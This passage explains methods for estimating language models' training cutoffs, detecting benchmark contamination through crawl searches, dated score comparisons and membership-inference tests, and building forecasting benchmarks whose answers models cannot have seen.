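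Questions can become harder over time for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen models released before the period in question. Between the first four months and the last four, the Qwen models' accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 47 for Sol and 50 for Astra. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 points, compared with 4 for the Qwen models, so its cutoff rests on a much smaller difference.

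### A worked example

Suppose a developer states that a model's knowledge ends on 31 January. A tester writes 40 questions about unpredictable events in January and another 40 for each of the next few months, and estimates that a model with no knowledge of the events would get 10% right by luck. That rate is realistic for open questions. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model's answers to 252 questions about events after its cutoff and found that 7.9% had received full marks through lucky guesses or grading errors.

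Guessing would produce about four correct answers a month. The model gets 32 right in January, 18 in February and 5 in March. If it can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, its expected share of correct answers is k + 0.1(1 − k). The tester can set this equal to the observed share and solve for k.

| Month | Correct out of 40 | Estimated share known | Chance of doing this well by luck |
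|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 78% | Effectively zero |
| February | 18 | 39% | About 1 in 80 million |
| March | 5 | 3% | 37% |

The model answered 18 of the February questions correctly, when chance alone would be expected to produce four. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, so the model knows about events in February, and the stated cutoff is wrong or at least does not cover all the training data. Someone looking for the steepest drop in scores might mistakenly place the cutoff at the end of January, because February's score is far below January's.

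The March result is harder to interpret. A model that knew nothing about the month would get five or more of the 40 questions right 37% of the time, so the result is no evidence of knowledge. It isn't good evidence of ignorance either, because a model that had learned four of the answers would score five or lower about 11% of the time. The tester can't distinguish a model that has seen no text from March from one that has learned a tenth of the month's events. In a backtest, knowing a tenth of the answers would be enough to spoil a close comparison.

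More questions would narrow the range, and checking the dates of the February events would also help. If the 18 correct answers are all about events before the 14th, the training data probably stops around then. If they are spread evenly over the month, the data may well continue into March with thinner coverage.

This check depends on the guessing rate, which is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share and accepted answers within 10% or five cents, whichever was larger. On results published from July to October 2026, Sol was right 31% of the time and an older Qwen model 4%. Unless OpenAI has updated Sol since releasing it on 9 July, it can't have learned most of those figures in training. It probably extrapolated from earlier quarters that the older model had never seen. A tester who used the older model to set the guessing rate would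 have mistaken good extrapolation for memory. At a guessing rate of 31%, a model would get at least 18 of 40 answers right by guessing about one time in 20, and February would no longer be a clear case.

### Why a wrong answer proves so little

If a model reliably answers questions about unpredictable events in February, its training data must include text written in February or later. This inference is strong as long as the answers weren't public earlier and didn't reach the model through a search tool or system prompt. To help check the first condition, the tester can search a dated archive for pages captured before the event that already give the answer.

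Wrong answers about March don't show that the training data lacks text from March. One reason is that the last months before a cutoff have thin coverage. People go on writing about an event for years, in follow-up reports, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. If the training data ends in July, it will include much of this later writing for an event from the previous year, but perhaps only a few news stories about one from late June. Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but Li and colleagues found that the model's financial knowledge had fallen to the low level by February. Their test, with 200 questions a month, did not detect about five months of training text.

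Models can also give an old answer even when the new one was almost certainly in their training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo2 models, with training data up to December 2023, about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was current in 2023 only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, which older text would have mentioned far more often.

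A model's size can also affect its measured cutoff. Meta states the same cutoff, December 2023, for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but Pęzik and colleagues measured March 2023 for the smaller one and September 2023 for the larger. The most likely explanation is that the smaller model retained less of its training data. In FinCutBench, the smallest Qwen model did so poorly throughout that Li and colleagues could detect no decline and reported no cutoff. Estimates based on perplexity seem less sensitive to size. Cheng and colleagues found the same best-fitting month for small and large versions of Pythia, perhaps because a model can have low perplexity on a text without being able to answer questions about it.

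Refusals hide more of a model's knowledge, because developers often train assistants to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff. A test that counts "I don't know" as ignorance will tend to reproduce the developer's stated cutoff. Li and colleagues asked the same questions about January to September 2026 with and without "I don't know" as an option. Without it, Astra got 53.8% right, which suggests that it knew about 38% of the answers and guessed the rest. With it, Astra declined 96.4% of the questions and its overall accuracy fell to 3.5%, although it was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered. A tester who had run only the version with "I don't know" would have concluded that Astra knew almost nothing about 2026. Pęzik and colleagues also allowed models to decline, which may partly explain why so many of their measured cutoffs came out early. They tracked refusals alongside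 the scores, so readers can at least see when the two change together.

A model trained in several rounds may not have a single cutoff. OLMo2 was trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more selective one, and the year implied by its verbs moved forward two years between the rounds. A further round might add just a few recent facts, too few to raise a monthly average but enough to reveal the answers to particular questions.

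Pęzik and colleagues suspect that some models show two drops because they were trained in separate rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 out of 2 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, then 0.05. The second drop fits the stated cutoff of January 2025. The first may have less to do with Anthropic's training, because 12 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a round of training in the same month. A change in the questions, or in how widely the web covered the events behind them, would explain the coincidence better. Unlike FinCutBench, the study has no older models as a control, so it can't determine which explanation is right.

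### Choosing a safe date

A tester running a backtest needs to know the latest date the training data could reach. Testing the model's knowledge gives only the earliest date the data could have ended. This can reveal that a stated cutoff is too early, but it can't show that later questions are uncontaminated. Only the release date sets a firm upper limit. That limit is most reliable for models with downloadable weights, because the tester can keep a copy. A developer can update a model behind an online service without changing its name, so the tester should record the exact version and the date of the test.

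Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but add that this may soon amount to using the release date, since developers are shortening the gap between the two. For example, Astra's training data may include material from as late as 6 August 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so even a one-month buffer would extend past the release.

Suppose the model in the worked example came out on 1 June. The tester should reject questions about events in January and February, because the model's answers have shown knowledge of both months. Questions from June onwards are safe from contamination. Those from March to May are doubtful, and the tester should report them separately if they are needed for a large enough sample. Paleka and colleagues point out a drawback of relying on questions from after the release. A test of a recent model will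 contain few questions, mostly ones that resolved within weeks, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts about next year.

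## Detecting benchmark material in training data

A model's measured cutoff shows roughly how recent its training data is, but not whether that data included a particular benchmark. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. They can search archived crawls for the benchmark's text, compare the model's scores on older and newer questions, or measure how well the model predicts the text.

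### Searching archived crawls for the questions

The most direct check is to look for the benchmark in the crawls that developers train on. A search for whole questions would miss copies with a changed word or a different layout, so testers cut each question into short overlapping pieces and count how many turn up. The pieces are often n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and n is commonly 13.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable. It covers the Pile, three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered training set drawn from about a decade of crawls up to 2022. They searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 from each:

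1. Take every 50-character string in the question that begins at the start of a word.
2. Count the strings that occur at least once anywhere in the collection.
3. Call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur, "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do, and "clean" if fewer than 20% do.

The strings can come from different pages, so a question made of stock phrases could count as dirty without appearing whole anywhere. Xu and colleagues therefore retrieved the matching documents and had a language model sort them. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9% appeared without the answer, and 1% were coincidences, such as a snippet of dialogue containing the line "Where do you buy vegetables?"

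The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for seven of the benchmarks. For SQuAD, the search was for the passages that the questions are about.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
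| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The AIME 2024 row is a useful check on the method. Nobody had written those questions when the two older collections ended, and the search found none of them there. The 10% in January 2025 is three questions out of 30. The SQuAD row shows how much two successive crawls can differ. The search found 2.7% of the passages in the January release and 33% in the next one, so it makes sense to search every release up to the model's cutoff.

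A match shows only that a model could have seen the question, since developers may remove benchmark questions before training. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes one way to find them. The procedure converts the benchmark text to lower case, removes common words and standard exam instructions, and indexes the remaining text as 13-word sequences. It discards sequences that also occur in the benchmark's practice questions, then searches the training data for the rest. The tool in *Olmo 3* (2025) also weights each matching sequence by its rarity, since a match on a common phrase seldom indicates contamination. An outsider who finds a question in Common Crawl usually can't tell whether the developer removed it before training.

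Even if the page stayed in the training data, the model may have retained little of it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that training on a text once, among an enormous number of others, has only a slight effect on the model.

Failing to find a match proves even less. The search by Xu and colleagues was exact and case-sensitive, so small edits sharply reduce the share of strings that match. A 300-character question with words averaging six characters, counting the space, has about 42 strings, and changing one character near the middle breaks roughly eight of them. The matching share falls to 81%, just enough for the question to count as dirty. A second edit elsewhere lowers it to about 62%, and an edit every 50 characters would make the question look clean. A paraphrase usually changes more than that, and a translation has almost no strings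 in common with the original.

A model can still learn from a reworded copy. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a small Pythia model on text containing four inserted copies of each of 200 SQuAD items. Exact copies left the strongest trace in the model's behaviour, paraphrases left a weaker one, and copies with shuffled words left the weakest.

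### Comparing scores on old and new questions

The second approach is to examine the model's answers instead of its possible sources. If a model does much better on questions published before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have learned some of the older ones in training. The comparison requires only a reliable publication date for each question, which programming contests and public exams usually provide.

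Roberts and colleagues applied this idea to dated programming problems in 2023. LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming competitions, later made it a routine part of testing. Both reported lower scores on problems released after the cutoff, and many researchers took such drops as a sign of contamination. However, the crawl search covered 880 LiveCodeBench problems and found none of them, although hundreds had been public since March 2024 or earlier. Perhaps the crawler never saved the contest pages, or copies elsewhere had different wording. The lower scores could also mean that the later problems were harder.

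In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from them into 1,643 multi-step problems. They then tested eight models with different cutoffs on these problems. If training on a paper helped a model solve problems based on it, scores should have been lower for papers posted after the model's cutoff. Instead they were higher by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

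The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. This time scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These drops are weak evidence on their own because the test had only about 2,000 blanks, five per paper. Each drop would have a standard error of about 2.2 points even if the papers were split equally between old and new. The same kind of question produced larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, for three other models on an earlier collection of papers.

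Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the first 400 problems so that the same code would still solve them, and the clear drop that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown disappeared. On multiple-choice questions about events listed in Wikipedia, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

The absence of a drop therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is clean. Zhang and colleagues studied OLMo2, whose training data is public. They took 40 papers known to be in that data and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential of 10,000 sampled documents for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of problems that o4-mini had written from the same papers. The o4-mini problems brought out much less of what the model had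 learned from the papers, even though it had trained on all of them.

A drop can also occur without contamination. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well models predicted text from successive months. BBC news from later months was harder to predict, while Wikipedia text stayed about equally predictable. In a sample classified by GPT-4o, nearly 98% of the Wikipedia texts dealt with historical subjects and about 92% of the BBC texts with recent ones. Scores on a test built from news could therefore fall just because the model knows less about recent people and events.

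### Using a second model as a control

As in FinCutBench, a model with an earlier cutoff can serve as a control for changes in difficulty. The two models' cutoffs divide the questions by date into three windows. Both models could have seen the questions in the oldest window, only the model with the later cutoff could have seen those in the middle window, and neither could have seen those in the newest. If contamination is raising the later model's score, its lead should widen in the middle window and shrink again in the newest.

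Here is an invented example with 200 questions in each window.

| Questions published | Earlier model | Later model | Later model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Between the cutoffs | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| After both cutoffs | 48% | 58% | 10 points |

These scores would make sense if the later model is about 10 points better and having seen the questions adds about nine points to either model's score. The estimated effect of contamination is the later model's extra lead in the middle window, 19 − 10 = 9 points.

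Unfortunately, 200 questions per window are too few to support it. An accuracy of p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 points for each score here. The excess combines four scores, two from the middle window and two from a control window, so their errors add up. Using the oldest window as the control and treating the scores as independent,

standard error = √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30)/200) ≈ 0.068

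or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from −4 to 22 points. It includes zero, so the result is compatible with no contamination at all, and also with an effect twice as large as the estimate.

Averaging the two control windows lowers the standard error to about 6 points, which is still too large. With a single control window, the tester would need nearly 900 questions per window for an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of nine points.

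Treating the scores as independent somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models answer the same questions and often miss the same ones. A tester can account for this by comparing the models question by question. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard error would be about 4.8 points, and the interval would only just include zero.

Adding more questions won't separate the effect of contamination from that of newer knowledge. The later model may do better in the middle window because it knows about a programming library released between the cutoffs, even if it hasn't seen any of the test problems. The excess lead measures both effects together. More questions also won't help when scores are near 100%, since the later model then has little room to extend its lead.

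Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked for contamination in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* Their benchmark gives a model the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a past date and asks for five research ideas. A forecast succeeds if at least one idea matches a paper from the next few months. They compared GPT-4.1's success rate for earlier periods, which its training data might have covered, with its rate for later ones. The rate was 74.36% for the earlier periods and 72.76% for the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5).

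The researchers don't treat this as evidence that the benchmark is uncontaminated. The two sets of periods differed in how many past papers the model could read, how many future papers could count as a match, and perhaps how difficult the topics were. A larger pool of future papers makes a lucky match more likely, which could hide or mimic the effect of contamination. For the same reason, they say that even the interval's upper end can't be taken as a limit on how much contamination helped. They had no second model with an earlier cutoff as a control, and they warn that a result for GPT-4.1 can't be extended to the Qwen models they also tested.

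### Measuring how predictable a text is

In the third approach, called membership inference, testers use the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a text to try to tell whether the model trained on it. Researchers call the training texts "members". The perplexity method described earlier uses the same probabilities to date a model's knowledge. Membership inference is harder because the tester wants an answer about a single text instead of an average over thousands.

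The best-known test is Min-K% Prob, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). It rests on the idea that an unseen text will usually contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data will contain fewer of them. The tester computes the probability of every token given the tokens before it, keeps the least likely k%, and averages their logarithms:

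Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the E tokens kept. Shi, Ajith and colleagues settled on k = 20. In a ten-token sentence, the score therefore depends on two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.26. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, it is −1.96, and the sentence is more likely to be a member. The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text above it.

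To evaluate the test, the researchers needed texts that models had definitely seen and texts that they definitely had not, and dates seemed to provide both. Their test set, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which most models' training data would include, and 394 created after 1 January 2023, which the tested models could not have seen. Min-K% Prob achieved an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for ordinary perplexity. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

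### Old and new texts differ anyway

The two halves of WikiMIA differ in content as well as in whether a model has seen them. Articles about events in 2023 mention different people, subjects and years from articles written before 2017. A test could separate the halves by these differences alone, without detecting whether a model was trained on the articles.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this is by building classifiers that never query the model being tested. One classifies a text only by which words it contains. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of WikiMIA's unseen articles, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. A rule that only checked whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%. Das and colleagues beat the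 best reported results on all eight test sets they examined. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a similar check on six test sets and found strong differences between members and non-members in every one.

These results show that a good score on WikiMIA is no evidence that Min-K% Prob works, but they don't prove that it detects nothing. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) provides more direct evidence against the method. It applied Min-K% Prob to two sets of Wikipedia text that were both outside the training data, one held out from the original collection and the other written after 2023. The method still separated them, so it was responding to when the text was written.

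Choosing texts from closer dates helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference with a March deadline. Writing style can also shift. Zhu and colleagues found that new research papers suddenly became easier for models to predict around March 2024, and suspect that people had begun to write more like ChatGPT. A test based on predictability could mistake such papers for training data.

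Some researchers have responded that their tests detect more than dates. *ReCaLL* (2024) introduced a test of how a text's probability changes when the tester puts unseen text in front of it. The test slightly outperformed a classifier that sees only the words on two dated test sets (AUCs of 81.2 against 79.9 and 76.0 against 75.6, out of 100), but the classifier did better on WikiMIA. Others have kept using dated test sets for lack of better ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) says that an updated WikiMIA probably has the same flaw, but uses it because few test sets work for OpenAI's closed models. *Gap-K%* (2026) also reports results on the original WikiMIA, alongside a second test set that doesn't depend on dates in the same way.

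Testers can at least run the blind check before a membership test, to see whether a simple classifier can separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts by their words alone. If it can, they should find better-matched texts before drawing any conclusion from the model.

### What remains after matching the texts

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to find out how well these tests work without help from dates. The researchers used OLMo 2's public training data to pair members with non-members from the same source, matching them on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date. They discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-word sequences in the training data. A classifier that saw only the words then did no better than chance at telling members from non-members.

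Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest of the 18, compares the model's perplexity on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Min-K% Prob scored 0.66 overall, but only 0.57 on text from the first and largest stage of training. ReCaLL scored 0.46, worse than guessing. When the researchers stopped matching the texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the score of plain perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression test by 0.31.

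Problems from purpose-built mathematics collections such as GSM8K were much easier to detect than other text, which is encouraging for people who test benchmarks. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. Mathematical discussions from web forums were not easier to detect, and the number of copies in the training data didn't explain the difference.

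Weak evidence about single texts can become stronger when a tester combines many of them. Shihab and colleagues worked out how many are needed. Suppose a test's average score for seen texts is e standard deviations away from its average for unseen texts, and the model has seen a fraction α of the benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester needs about

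m = (2.486/(α × e))²

questions. The formula can be turned around to give the smallest contaminated share that a benchmark of a given size could reveal. The table below does this for 200 questions, converting the AUCs above into values of e on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column allows for the tester having only 200 matched unseen questions for comparison.

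| Test and material | AUC | e | Smallest detectable share, unseen average known exactly | Smallest detectable share, 200 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob, first-stage training text | 0.57 | 0.25 | 70% | 99% |
| Best test, all material | 0.68 | 0.66 | 27% | 38% |
| Effective tests, purpose-built mathematics | 0.86 | 1.53 | 12% | 16% |

If a model had seen 20% of a 200-question benchmark, only the tests on purpose-built mathematics would be likely to reveal it, so a report of "no evidence of contamination" from either of the others would mean very little. The shares are rough estimates, probably stated more precisely than small samples justify. In nine controlled trials, Shihab and colleagues found that the formula failed every time at the small sample sizes it recommended. Simulating the planned test beforehand worked better.

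Combining texts also requires a comparison set that the model has not seen and that closely resembles the benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three whole-dataset methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases. On samples from the Pile, the method from *LLM Dataset Inference* was right in 28 of 32 cases when they gave it a matched, unseen comparison set. With a poorly matched set, such as a benchmark's test questions when the suspect texts were its practice questions, the difference between the two could produce a false positive. A second method, which generates an artificial comparison set, was right in only 12 of the same 32 cases, because 2,000 documents were too few to generate convincing text.

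The third method needs no comparison set. It puts other examples from the same dataset in front of a text and checks whether they help the model predict it. Examples from a dataset the model hasn't trained on usually help, because they reveal its format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, they add little and may interfere with what it memorized. Zarzecki and colleagues found that this method gave high scores to both the training and test portions of the Pile. The method may show that a model has learned a kind of text, but not which part of the collection it trained on.

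Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea for models whose probabilities aren't available. They had the model predict the next token at 16 selected points in each of 100 documents, with and without the extra examples, and counted how often the examples turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. In one patent text that a small Pythia model had trained on, the examples made 11 right predictions wrong and corrected two wrong ones. In a patent text from 2025, they made one right prediction wrong and corrected ten. Across 11 open models, the method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95.

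The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the objection about dates applies here too. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a difference in period can't easily explain why relevant examples would make predictions worse. Their argument seems reasonable, though a test on matched texts would be more convincing.

The method did not work on the commercial models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of the chosen points. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate datasets the models had probably seen from the 2026 datasets. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of the five models, although Xu and colleagues had found more than a quarter of its sampled questions in a single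 public training set. It is therefore more likely that the test failed than that the models had not seen the material. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict such familiar material almost perfectly, so the extra examples change few predictions.

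## Writing questions the model cannot have seen answered

Because tests for contamination miss so much, many testers write new questions whose answers became public only after the models' training data ended. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the latest training cutoff among the models in the test. They all have to answer the same questions, so the newest model sets the date.
2. Add a safety margin, since training data can run past a stated cutoff.
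3. Look for material that first became public after that date.
4. Date each item by its earliest appearance anywhere, which may be well before the date on the copy in hand.
5. Write the question, then check that its wording doesn't reveal the answer and that a model can't easily guess it.
6. Set an expiry date, after which new models may have trained on the answer.

### A factual benchmark made from new papers

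*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) follows most of these steps to test whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical studies. Each of the 25 tasks comes from a paper that analysed public data, such as a national health survey. The agent receives the research question and the name of the data source, but neither the data nor the paper. It has 90 minutes to download the data, analyse it and report a result. It passes if its estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval or, when the paper reports only an association, if it gets the direction and statistical significance right.

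The latest stated cutoff among the eight models was June 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5. The 25 papers first appeared between July and September, which leaves almost no margin. At least ten of them were public by 6 August, and GPT-6 Astra's training material may extend to that date. If the researchers had accepted only papers that appeared after Astra's release on 3 September, they would have kept at most four.

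Biomedical papers often appear on a preprint server months before a journal publishes them, and online before they appear in print. Li and colleagues dated each paper by its earliest appearance in any of these places, and excluded 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. The journal dates alone would have made these papers look new, although models could have learned the findings from the preprints.

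Some databases also supply false dates, filling in 1 January when a record has no month or day. Suppose a paper came out in November 2026 and its record says 1 January 2026. A tester looking for new papers would wrongly reject it, which does little harm, but a search tool limited to papers from before July 2026 would wrongly return it. Li and colleagues therefore treated 1 January as a placeholder when they screened papers. They also built search tools that check each record's date a second time and block the paper the task is based on.

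The wording of a question must not hint at the finding. The instructions for drafting BioStudyBench's questions ruled out result numbers, the paper's title, and terms such as "protective" and "risk factor". For a task on blood magnesium and depression among American adults, a neutral question asks for the odds ratio and whether there is an association. Asking about magnesium *deficiency* would suggest that low levels do harm, which would be misleading because the paper found no association.

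A model may still guess an answer it has never seen. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the questions from 2,131 candidate papers, without data or tools. For 85% of the papers, Sol reported that it did not know the finding. When those papers had found an effect, it predicted the direction and significance correctly 81% of the time. Its success rate was about the same for papers from July, August and September, which suggests that it was extrapolating from earlier research rather than remembering the papers. It was right about only 16% of the papers that found no effect, because it usually predicted one.

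The researchers gave low priority to findings that Sol had predicted. Together with the other filters, this reduced 404,019 records to 25 tasks, or about one in 16,000. Date restrictions account for only a small part of that reduction. Most papers used newly collected data, relied on data that outsiders can't obtain, or contained no single claim that a program could score.

As a further check, every model attempted every task both with and without data and tools. The models passed 56% to 95% of the tasks with them and 24% to 51% without them. The lower figures show how much of a score could come from prior knowledge, whether through good guesses or contamination. This control is worth running on any new benchmark, since even perfect dating cannot prevent a model from guessing correctly.

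### How a forecasting question can reveal its answer

Anyone who writes a backtest after the event knows what happened, and that knowledge can get into the questions. The risk is greatest when the writer works from a news article that reports the outcome. Chandak, Goel and colleagues used this method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) to build OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions for training forecasting models. One language model read about 248,000 articles from CC-News and wrote up to three questions about each. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly settle, chose the best one from each article, and looked for wording that gave away the answer.

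More than 40% of the selected questions contained the exact answer, although the instructions prohibited it. The second model fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the answer's text caught the rest. When the researchers trained a model on unedited questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

A text search can't catch subtler clues. One of OpenForesight's sample questions asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Even without the name, the question reveals that Ukraine will have a new prime minister by that date. This could help a model considerably, because Chandak and colleagues let models read only news published at least a month before the resolution date.

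Late reporting can also make a model seem to have forecast an answer it found in earlier news. This can happen if an article appears two weeks after an event and the tester uses the article's date as the resolution date. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each question resolved, and discarded questions that had resolved too early. After this and other checks, 302 of the original 1,000 questions remained.

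Even when a question is worded well, the choice of event can reveal the answer, because news reports cover things that happened far more than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from daily news, about whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows how the benchmark was made should answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the benchmark's questions are this specific, though they concede that this judgment is subjective. Adding altered versions that resolve the other way helps only partly, because the questions remain oddly specific.

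To measure how much the questions themselves hint at their answers, researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions, with no news to read. It answered up to 80% of Daily Oracle's four-option questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. It scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, two platforms where people forecast events. This check is easy to repeat. A score slightly above chance may only reflect that the model has learned which kinds of events are common, but a score far above chance means that the questions contain clues.

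News-based sets also leave out reasonable questions. Someone writing questions before a company shut down might well have asked about its next quarterly revenue, but journalists write little about a company after it closes, so later articles are unlikely to prompt that question.

Finally, a model can sometimes answer a long-running question just by knowing that it has already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Similarly, if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has resolved by 2024, the event has almost certainly happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in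 a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues.

These questions also penalize honest forecasters. A tester might write 100 questions about events that each have a 30% chance of happening before 2036. If four of the events have happened by the time of the test and the tester keeps only resolved questions, the four that remain all have the answer yes. A forecaster who correctly put each chance at 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern can answer 100% every time and get zero, a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed *any* of the possible answers, which would exclude all 100 of these until 2036.

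### Working forwards from the forecast date

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* by choosing events from what people knew at the forecast date. Their benchmark, FABENCH, has 287 yes-or-no questions with a forecast date (t0) of 1 July 2026.

Many of the questions concern scheduled announcements, such as company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics. An AI agent finds them in calendars published before t0, and a template turns each one into a question. For example, one question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. A writer who knew the result might be tempted to choose a threshold close to it, which would give the model a clue. FABENCH instead uses fixed rules that depend only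 on information from before t0:

| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | The latest first-published value |
| Central bank decisions | The interest rate in force |
| Company earnings | The midpoint of the company's guidance or, without guidance, the previous year's earnings per share |
| Financial markets | The closing value on 30 June |
| Weather | The value for the same month in 2025, or the official normal |
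| Film openings | The opening of the previous film in the series |

For one-off events such as elections and drug approvals, the agent searches news and event calendars from before t0. The researchers also took questions from Polymarket, keeping markets that were open at t0 and had since resolved. These questions keep the market's wording and resolution rule, so the price just before t0 serves as a human forecast of the same question. A second agent then checks the questions the first agent wrote for ambiguous resolution rules, events that were no longer open at t0, and information from after t0.

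The first release departed from this plan, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the first round, the agents searched the open web and could see some of the outcomes. This round produced all 56 agent-written questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of those on health. The agents kept to sources from before t0 only in the second round. The checking agent belonged to the same model family as the writing agents and had no web search, so it might have missed an event already settled by 1 July. Human experts also made the final choice of Polymarket questions after the outcomes were known.

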